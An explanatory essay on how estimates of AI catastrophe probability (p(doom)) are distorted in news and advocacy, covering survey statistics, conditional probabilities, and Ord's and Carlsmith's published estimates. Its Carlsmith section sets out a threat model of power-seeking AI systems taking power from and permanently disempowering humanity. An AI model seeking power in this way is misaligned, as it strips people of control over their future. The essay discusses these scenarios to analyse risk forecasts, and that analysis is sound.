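# How estimates of AI catastrophe probability get distorted on the way to the public

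## What a probability of AI catastrophe says

People who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe, informally called p(doom). They differ in what they count as a catastrophe, what period they have in mind and what they assume about the future, so two people who both say "10%" may hold quite different views. Most readers see these figures second-hand, in news reports, speeches and policy papers, which often leave out these details.

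In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X about the possibility that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Chen (2026) quoted that sentence correctly in the body of a news article, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, but the headline attributes the figure to Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. The headline also changes more than 10% to 10% and ends the period in 2030 instead of 2036. The 2030 date comes from Coxon, who had warned that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but the warning Chen quotes has no percentage in it.

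### Where the term came from

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a rationality forum where many early discussions of AI risk took place. Tyler was a sceptic, and in a 2010 comment he advised readers not to ask for a p(DOOM) from an organisation that raises money by warning of doom. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a published discussion in late 2021, and it reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

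Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) introduced p(doom) to readers as "a score out of 100". The writer then gave a personal figure of "maybe 0.05", which is one chance in 2,000 on a scale out of 100 but one in 20 on the 0-to-1 scale that mathematicians use.

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, urged people worried about AI to stop using the term, mainly because it covers too many quantities. It can mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years or within 80 to 200 years. It can also mean the chance that we die soon after someone builds human-level AI, or soon after someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and there are about ten other meanings. These probabilities could differ widely, and people may disagree about each for different reasons.

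### The parts of an estimate

To interpret a published figure, a reader needs to know what event it refers to, what condition it assumes, what time period it covers, whose judgement it is, what kind of statistic it is, and what date it is from.

The event is whatever would have to happen for the forecast to come true. Many writers use the term "existential catastrophe", which means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects that some people may survive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from disempowerment, the permanent loss of human control over the future. Disempowerment need not involve any deaths, and they point out that it could coexist with material prosperity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, define "doom" to include near-extinction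 and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, but to exclude a world in which AI systems hold political power and leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. They remark that doom has a lower probability under a stricter definition. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster cannot give extinction the higher probability.

A reader's comment under King's essay shows how people can misread each other's p(doom) when they define doom differently. Alice puts hers at 90%, meaning disempowerment, while Bob puts his at 5%, meaning extinction. Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress, but Alice comes away believing that he expects humans to stay in charge. They agree that disempowerment is likely and disagree about whether it is tolerable, but neither of them could tell this from the two numbers.

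The horizon is the period within which the event would have to happen. Hubinger's is ten years, while Cappelen and colleagues use a few thousand. A longer horizon can raise the probability of an event but never lower it, so a figure without a horizon has no definite meaning. The date of an estimate matters too, because "the next decade" ends later each time someone repeats it, and because forecasters change their minds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that AI had changed dramatically in the year before Hubinger's post.

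A condition is an assumption on which an estimate depends. Axios quotes one from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano expects a permanent loss of control "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). Christiano adds that if this happens, most people "could die". This describes a possible outcome under two conditions and is not a prediction that most people will die.

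Knowing who gave a probability doesn't fully settle whose judgement it reflects. King mentions the difference between a person's "inside view", which is the answer their own reasoning leads to, and the figure they settle on after considering everything else, including the opinions of people who disagree. The same forecaster can honestly report either figure.

When the figure comes from a group, it combines many answers into one number, such as the mean or the median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size. If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 72% (invented numbers), the median would be 5%. The mean would be 20%, four times as high, because of the one answer of 72%.

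The mean and median can differ widely in real surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey in which experts gave the year by which they saw a 50% probability of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI able to do most human jobs as well as people do. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The scale ran to the year 5000, so a few very late answers could move the mean by decades without changing the median. The question also asked experts to assume that scientific work would continue "without major negative disruption", and a report of either number should include that condition. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* quotes a mean estimate of about 14% among AI researchers for the probability of catastrophe. The 2023 survey with that mean had a median of 5%, so a writer who says "researchers think the risk is 14%" has chosen the mean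 without telling the reader.

### A degree of belief

Each of these figures is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes that something will happen. *What is "p(doom)"?* compares them to a sports fan's judgement that a team has a 20% chance of winning. The fan might accept a bet at 4 to 1 against that team even if the two sides had never played each other, so there were no past results to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also states that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

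The Cosmos Institute's essay concludes from this that the number is close to worthless. It begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check Graunt's sums, but human extinction has no reference class, meaning a set of similar cases from which to calculate a percentage. A forecaster could class it as "new technology going wrong" or "species-level catastrophe", and each choice suggests a different answer. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, earned those records on questions that resolve soon and resemble earlier ones, so the records don't establish that they can forecast extinction accurately.

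The usual defence of giving a probability is that words are vaguer. "I'm optimistic" can mean a risk below 1% to one person and below 20% to another, and using numbers makes that disagreement visible. This seems right, but stating an estimate as a number doesn't make it accurate.

That dispute matters little to whether an estimate is repeated accurately. If p(doom) is a report of what somebody believes, a headline that changes the event or the date misreports that belief. Anyone can check whether Hubinger wrote "by 2030", even though nobody can yet check whether 10% is the right figure for the next decade.

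### Conditional and overall probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. In the usual notation, P(C|A) is the probability of C given A. To get from conditional figures to an overall one, a forecaster takes the probability of catastrophe in each possible case, weights it by how likely that case is, and adds up:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A)

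The following numbers are invented. Let A be the arrival of superintelligence by 2040, and C an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2050. A forecaster believes that A has a probability of 0.4, that catastrophe has a probability of 0.25 if A happens, and that it has a probability of 0.01 if A does not, since weaker systems or a later superintelligence could still do the damage. Then:

P(C) = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.1 + 0.006 = 0.106

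The overall risk is 10.6%. The same sum is easier to see in 1,000 imagined futures.

| | Catastrophe by 2050 | No catastrophe by 2050 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by 2040 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| No superintelligence by 2040 | 6 | 594 | 600 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

A journalist who writes that this forecaster sees "a 25% risk of AI catastrophe" is using the forecaster's own number, but it applies only to the 400 futures in the top row, 100 of which end in catastrophe. Across all 1,000 futures, the forecaster's estimate is 10.6%, less than half as high. A politician who says "even if we build superintelligence by 2040, the risk is only 10.6%" makes the opposite mistake, giving the forecaster's overall estimate when the estimate for that case is 25%.

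The overall figure also combines two beliefs that readers may want to keep apart: how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be. Suppose a second forecaster agrees with the first about the danger in both cases but gives superintelligence by 2040 a probability of 0.9. Her overall figure is 22.6%, which is higher than the first forecaster's only because she expects superintelligence sooner.

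Expected precautions affect estimates in the same way. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may still give a low overall probability because they are confident that governments will step in. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models whether rival states would keep to an agreement on AI, rightly treats survey answers as overall probabilities that already allow for international coordination. It notes that the risk without coordination "would presumably be higher".

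Cappelen and colleagues describe a longer chain, with four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban stops it, the goals of powerful systems turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They ask how likely each safeguard is to work if the earlier ones have failed. Doom requires all four to fail, so if each had a 50% chance of failing at its turn (again an invented number), the risk would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Someone who reported only the last probability in the chain as the risk of doom would put it at 50%.

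### Four errors, and two things that are not errors

Rewording an estimate distorts it if the number then refers to a different event, condition, period, group or statistic. Four kinds of distortion matter most for AI forecasts.

The journalist in the example repeated a conditional probability as if it were unconditional. This mistake is easy to make because the condition often appears in an earlier sentence or in the question the forecaster was answering. The politician made the opposite mistake, adding a condition to a figure that had none.

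Transposing a conditional means swapping its two halves, so that P(A|C) replaces P(C|A). In the table, 100 of the 400 futures with superintelligence end in catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe given superintelligence is 25%. Superintelligence comes first in 100 of the 106 catastrophes, so the probability that it came first, given a catastrophe, is 94%. Someone who read the 94% as the danger of superintelligence would overstate it by a factor of almost four. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy when it occurs in court. It differs from dropping a condition, which leaves out half of the statement.

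The same percentage means something different if the event or time horizon attached to it changes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Christiano at 50% among estimates of the risk of human extinction. His 50% was for a broader outcome, that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future within 10 years of building powerful AI". Business Insider had reported that he put the probability of AI taking over and killing most humans at 10% to 20%. The two figures are compatible because they refer to different events, but it is wrong to list the 50% as an estimate of extinction risk.

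The fourth error is mistaking a share of respondents for a probability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids it, reporting that 38% of respondents to a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. The 38% is the share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more, so "Experts see a 38% chance of disaster" would misreport the result. The share also depends on the threshold, and counting those who gave at least 5%, or at least 50%, could produce a very different figure from the same answers.

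No headline can hold every qualification, so some shortening is unavoidable. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, left Hubinger's name out of the headline but kept "over" and ended with "within next decade". Someone who reads only the headline still learns the event, the time horizon and that one researcher holds the view. That is fair simplification, and so is rounding 10.6% to "about one in ten". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept the ten years but dropped "more than", which turns a minimum into a best guess. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) keeps the minimum but leaves the horizon out of the headline. Readers then have to guess the period, and anyone who assumes "this century" has a different forecast in mind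 from Hubinger's.

Repeating a poor estimate accurately does not distort it. The Business Insider writer gave a very low p(doom), citing "something magic and enduring about humanity". This is weak evidence about AI, but a newspaper that reprinted the figure with its scale and reasoning would still have reported it faithfully, and readers could judge its worth for themselves.

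## The surveys of AI researchers

Many claims about what AI researchers think of the risk come from one series of surveys, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. The 2022 and 2023 surveys each asked researchers several questions about human extinction, and the results depend on the question, so readers need to know which question a figure comes from.

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses, for a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future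 of AI*, published as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in October 2025.

### The questions and the answers

Three of the questions concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asks how likely "future AI advances" are to cause this. The second, in the AI Impacts questionnaire since 2022, asks about a more specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, new in 2023, repeats the first and adds "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts assigned these questions at random, and no respondent saw more than one.

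A fourth question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that HLMI will exist at some point, respondents divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
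| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | not reported |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | not reported |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
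| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

A minority of very high answers pulls the means well above the medians. At the other end, a quarter of those who answered the HLMI question in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

Grace and colleagues usually describe the last column as the share who gave "at least" 10%, but in one place they write "greater than" 10%. The difference matters because many people are likely to choose a round number like 10%. "At least" is right, because the median answer to the question about control is exactly 10%, and it would be higher if 51% of respondents had given more than 10%.

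### A higher probability for a narrower event

Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet in both rounds, the median answer to the narrower question was twice the median answer to the broader one. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, since different people answered each question, or that it might come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. The narrower question gives respondents such a picture by mentioning people losing control of AI.

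Chance was a reasonable explanation for the gap between the two questions in 2022, when each had about 150 answers. It became much less plausible when the 2023 survey found the same two medians in far larger groups. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and the spread of answers implies a standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance) of about 1.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys.

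The medians make the gap look bigger than it is. Among people who got the broader question, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who got the narrower one. If most people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as the share giving at least 10% passes half, so a difference of about four percentage points was enough to double it.

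Some respondents may also have misread the narrower question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans were unable to control AI. That conditional probability could be higher than the overall risk without contradiction. The published results don't show how many people read it that way.

A second inconsistency is harder to explain by differences between groups, because in 2023 nearly everyone answered both the HLMI question and one of the extinction questions. The HLMI question assumes that very powerful AI will arrive and counts any extremely bad outcome. Its probabilities should normally be at least as high as those for extinction or disempowerment without that assumption, but they were lower, with a mean of 9% against 14% to 19%. Perhaps people give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked only about extinction.

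A reply to *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most researchers have no settled probability of an AI catastrophe and produce a number when a survey asks for one. The inconsistencies in their answers partly support this. The stable medians from 2022 to 2023 don't refute it, because people who improvise answers to the same question may improvise similar ones. The answers are good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the risk, but a report that treats the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful reads too much into them.

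### How "half of AI researchers" became a slogan

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign about the harms of technology, released a talk called "The AI Dilemma". The first takeaway on the page for Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) is that half of AI researchers see "a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct" because they cannot control AI. This claim restates the median answer to the 2022 question about control, which was 10%, meaning that about half of the answers were 10% or more. Someone using the broader question could say only that half of respondents gave at least 5%.

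The slogan keeps the cause but leaves out "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who gave 10% because they feared that humans would survive without any power therefore appears to have given extinction a 10% chance. The slogan also refers to AI researchers in general, while the survey supports a statement about half of 162 respondents, and 17% of the people invited answered the survey. According to The Singju Post's transcript of the talk, the speaker repeats the line for emphasis but leaves out extinction the second time, so the 10% refers to no stated event.

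Harris and Raskin also discussed the survey in a television interview with Lester Holt. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, Holt says that "nearly half" of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". Both phrases match the HLMI question, where the figure was 48%. Holt describes the event more faithfully than the talk does, but he omits the assumption that HLMI will exist. Anyone who saw both the talk and the interview would probably have thought they reported the same result.

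The physicist Max Tegmark then wrote in TIME, in a passage Futurism quoted, that half of AI researchers gave AI an "at least ten percent chance of causing human extinction". He left out the inability to control AI, which was the only sign of which question the number came from, so his sentence is about extinction from AI in general. The closest 2022 question had a median of 5%, so fewer than half of its respondents can have given 10% or more. In the 2023 round, 47% gave at least 10%, which is closer to Tegmark's claim, although that figure still covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

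Sundin reports in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 81 of the 162 people who answered the question gave 10% or more. He criticises the historian Yuval Noah Harari for writing in The New York Times that "over 700 top academics" had answered it. About 700 people answered some part of the survey. With only 162 answers, a true share of 50% could by chance show up as anything from about 42% to 58%.

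Sundin's correction itself contains an error. He puts the question's response rate at 4%, dividing 162 answers by the 4,271 people invited to the survey. But AI Impacts showed the question only to a random subset of respondents, and more than 90% of people who saw any given question in 2022 answered it. Random assignment makes the result less precise, but it does not favour worried people over unworried ones. People's decisions to decline the whole survey could have that effect, so the relevant figure is the survey's overall response rate of 17%.

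Sundin makes a better point with the HLMI question. Fifty people (9%) gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50%, while 110 people (20%) gave an extremely good outcome a probability that high. He offers a mock headline announcing a 50% chance of paradise. A campaigner for faster AI development could make a slogan from those answers as easily as Harris and Raskin made theirs.

### The aeroplane comparison

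Harris and Raskin followed the slogan by asking whether you would board a plane if half of the engineers who made it told you there was a 10% chance that everyone on board would go down. The comparison shows more vividly than a percentage might that 10% is an enormous risk of death. A passenger could sensibly refuse it even if the other half of the engineers thought the plane was safer.

The comparison also changes the estimate. The engineers give the probability of a crash if you board. The survey question does not assume that anyone builds an AI too powerful to control, so the answers already account for the chance that no one does. A researcher who answered 10% might think the risk is far higher if such an AI is built. In other respects, the comparison makes the survey answers sound more alarming than they are. A flight is over in hours, while the survey question set no time limit, and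 a crash kills the passengers, while some people might survive losing control of the future.

Sundin objects that there is no plane, or even a blueprint for one. In his view, asking today's researchers about superintelligence is like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. Aircraft engineers can consult test results and records of earlier crashes, while the surveyed researchers were guessing about a machine that did not exist. Comparing the two makes the researchers' guesses sound more authoritative than they were. The 10% isn't necessarily too high, since the Wright brothers could just as easily have underestimated the danger, but it is much less reliable than an engineer's figure would be.

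### A 5% chance, or 5% of researchers

When the results of the 2023 round appeared in January 2024, the headlines changed from "half" to "5%". Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* was typical. Semafor wrote that a majority of researchers thought there was a 5% chance of an existential threat, but the majority had given at least 5%. It also wrote that nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". In the survey, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, assuming HLMI will exist. A researcher who answered 1% would also agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the share who agreed was at least that high and probably higher.

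Gizmodo left out the same threshold. It reports that about half of the optimists, those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, gave human extinction a "non-zero" possibility. In fact, 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. "Non-zero" makes them sound less worried than they were, since it would include someone who answered one in a million.

The news site Decrypt reported the 5% probability as the share of researchers who saw a danger, which makes concern look rare. In the survey, more than half of the researchers gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 5% or more.

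Specialists make this mistake too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), itself a survey of AI experts, cites an AI Impacts forecast of when AI will exceed human performance and says that "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026". The 10% was the probability attached to 2026, not the share of experts who named that year. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%, so 2061 was not the median expert's answer either.

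### Timelines that assume no disruption

The most quoted date from the 2023 round is 2047, the year by which the combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible, compared with 2060 in the 2022 round. As in the older survey whose median was 2040, respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues keep this condition in their abstract ("If science continues undisrupted"), but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* omits it when giving its date of 2061.

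A war or a severe pandemic could delay AI by years, so dropping this condition makes HLMI sound more certain than respondents said it was. As an invented example, suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 if there is no disruption, and a 20% chance of a disruption that would rule it out by then. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted science. The survey's other question about full automation asked when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Its 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much, but they mention the missing assumption and the earlier questions about particular jobs as possible causes. The HLMI date also depended on the question's format. The 50% point was 17 years away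 when people named the year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they gave the probability for a given year.

None of the extinction questions includes the assumption about science. A writer who combines the two results into "a 5% chance of extinction by 2047" has invented a forecast, because respondents were not asked for that probability.

### Who answered, and what the questions suggested

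Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticism from researchers who received the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to those that assume HLMI will be built. This is a fair objection to a report that quotes the 38% without stating that assumption. It is a weaker objection to the 5% median, because two of the extinction questions did not assume HLMI and had the same median.

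Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without describing how it would happen. More detail might well have made the answers more considered, but not necessarily lower. The question about control briefly described a mechanism, and respondents gave it higher probabilities.

The more serious worry is selection bias. If people who find the topic silly ignore the invitation, those who respond will be more concerned than researchers in general. Dietterich's refusal shows how this could happen. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Few people, then, can have quit in protest when they reached the questions about extinction.

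Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so the overall median can't be the result of committed worriers answering in large numbers. This doesn't establish what the 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond believe, since people can ignore a survey about the future of AI without having thought about extinction. The accurate phrase is therefore "half of respondents", not "half of researchers".

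Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation and suspects that busy senior people often do. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Among those who did respond, 59% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, nearly the same as the 58% of all respondents. But the share was 48% among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field, so a survey with more of them might have found somewhat less concern. Mitchell also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have answered differently.

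Other critics object that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival. Grace answers that such funding is easy to get, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents, which is done to reduce bias. Scientific American gives no evidence that funders influenced the questions. Readers can judge the wording for themselves if they see the question alongside the result.

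### Other surveys

Other surveys have produced different figures, partly because they asked different questions. Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey in which 524 machine learning researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. A 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers measured agreement instead of probability, and 36% of respondents agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

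Sceptics have their own slogan, that only 3% of AI researchers worry about such risks, which comes from a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London. AI Impacts, which has a stake in the comparison, says this survey was 53% larger than its own 2023 round but had a response rate of only 4%. The 3% is compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance while worrying much more about disinformation. AI Impacts also ran a 2024 round, whose results Grace described in the FAQ as "coming soon".

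### The Harvard audience study

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard book talk the broader extinction question from the 2023 survey. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, compared with a median of 5% among the AI researchers.

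The two groups answered different questions. Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This turns an overall probability into a conditional one, so someone who expects strict regulation could consistently give a much higher answer to their version. The paper acknowledges that the added words may have raised the answers. It also points out that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and that more than two years of rapid progress in AI separated the surveys.

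The answer format also changed. The researchers had typed in a number, but the Harvard audience picked one of seven ranges. The audience's medians of 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two adjacent ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median moved up by one range. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

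Even that smaller rise is hard to interpret. The answers were anonymous, but as Kestin and Soares concede, people who have just heard an author argue that AI will kill everyone may still feel some pressure to agree. No comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer after the talk, and two gave a lower one, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

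The first sentence of the paper's abstract mentions "unimpeded AI development". The second gives the 70% as the probability of existential risk "from advanced AI", so anyone who quotes only the second will drop the condition.

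## Estimates published with their assumptions: Ord, Carlsmith, Christiano and AI 2027

Toby Ord, Joseph Carlsmith, Paul Christiano and the scenario *AI 2027* set their own questions and stated the assumptions behind their answers, whereas survey respondents answer someone else's questions and rarely get to explain what they meant. Reporters could look these assumptions up, yet many reports still attached the numbers to the wrong event or the wrong kind of date.

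### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about one in six. He estimated the risk from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) at one in ten, the largest of any source, and the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", so an event can count even if people survive it. He also asked readers not to treat his figures as objective or precise. The forum essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his explanation that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude", meaning they could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Ord clearly considers AI far more dangerous than nuclear war, to which he gave about one chance in 1,000, but the difference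 between 10% and 15% for AI would mean very little.

AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported the estimate well. The full headline includes "existential catastrophe" and "within 100 years", and the article explains that a disaster could kill billions without counting as an existential catastrophe. It describes the worst case as "total extinction or irreversible civilizational collapse", which is nearly right but leaves out disempowerment.

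80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Ord advises, interviewed him when the book came out. The introduction to the interview, *#72*, describes humanity's future as having "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century". Extinguishing humanity's future is close to Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, but a hurried reader will probably take the phrase to mean extinction. "This century" also ends about 20 years before Ord's 100-year period does. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the interviewer had copied out 87 facts from the book. English has no everyday word for an existential catastrophe, so people tend to use a word for death instead.

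### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked a narrower question than Ord. He wanted to know how likely it is that AI systems with the wrong objectives will take power from humanity by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises:

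1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and persuasion, and that can make plans and understand what power would do for them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
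4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause great harm (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones, so the probability that all six are true is a product:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1,2) × P(4|1–3) × P(5|1–4) × P(6|1–5)

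Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and arrived at about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

When an estimate is the product of six probabilities, modest changes to each can double it. For example, if every premise had a probability of 60% (an invented figure), the product would be 4.7%. At 70% each, it would be 11.8%.

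With the same invented figures, someone who assumed that people will be able to build these systems by 2070 would leave out the 60% for the first premise, and the risk would rise from 4.7% to 7.8%. A report that quotes Carlsmith's 5% as the danger from such systems once they are possible therefore understates his view.

Carlsmith's 5% covers one route to catastrophe, and he mentions that there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI", so it isn't his p(doom). It already takes account of people fighting back. Before estimating the fifth premise, he considers how companies might recall products and how governments might pass laws, sign agreements or ban some systems altogether after early accidents. The estimate also doesn't require mass death, since he thinks a system could gain much of its power peacefully, for example by selling useful goods and services.

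*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument carefully. A table in its appendix sets his premises beside the review's own claims, warns that the two lists "are not identical", and keeps disempowerment and existential catastrophe on separate lines, as he did. A newspaper paragraph might have room only for "5% by 2070". Carlsmith revised that figure in 2022, but his abstract still gives 5% first, with the revision in brackets after it.

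A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* worried that readers who don't know what specialists believe will remember the lowest number in an author's range. One example was a 2019 essay by Christiano, whose phrasing led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent AI takeover was fairly unlikely. Missing context can make an estimate seem too high or too low. A reader who takes Carlsmith's 5% for the total risk from AI will think he is less worried than he is.

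### Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

Some critics think Carlsmith's method pushes the answer down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had described the problem years earlier and called it the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six things Trump would have to do to win and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. After Trump had done the first four, Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance that he would do the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

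Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people forget to update. To estimate the probability of the fifth stage, a forecaster has to imagine that the first four have already happened and ask what else would then be true. A candidate who has survived four tests is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance of passing the fifth should be higher.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A forecaster thinks powerful AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of two steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, and the chance of the second rises to 82%:

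P(second|first) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The right answer is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%.

People may also avoid giving high probabilities because they have read that experts are overconfident. The wiki page *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the markets' estimate for Trump required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Either number might have sounded rash on its own. A sceptic can exploit this caution by listing more stages, since twenty stages that each sound likely, at 90%, multiply to only 12%.

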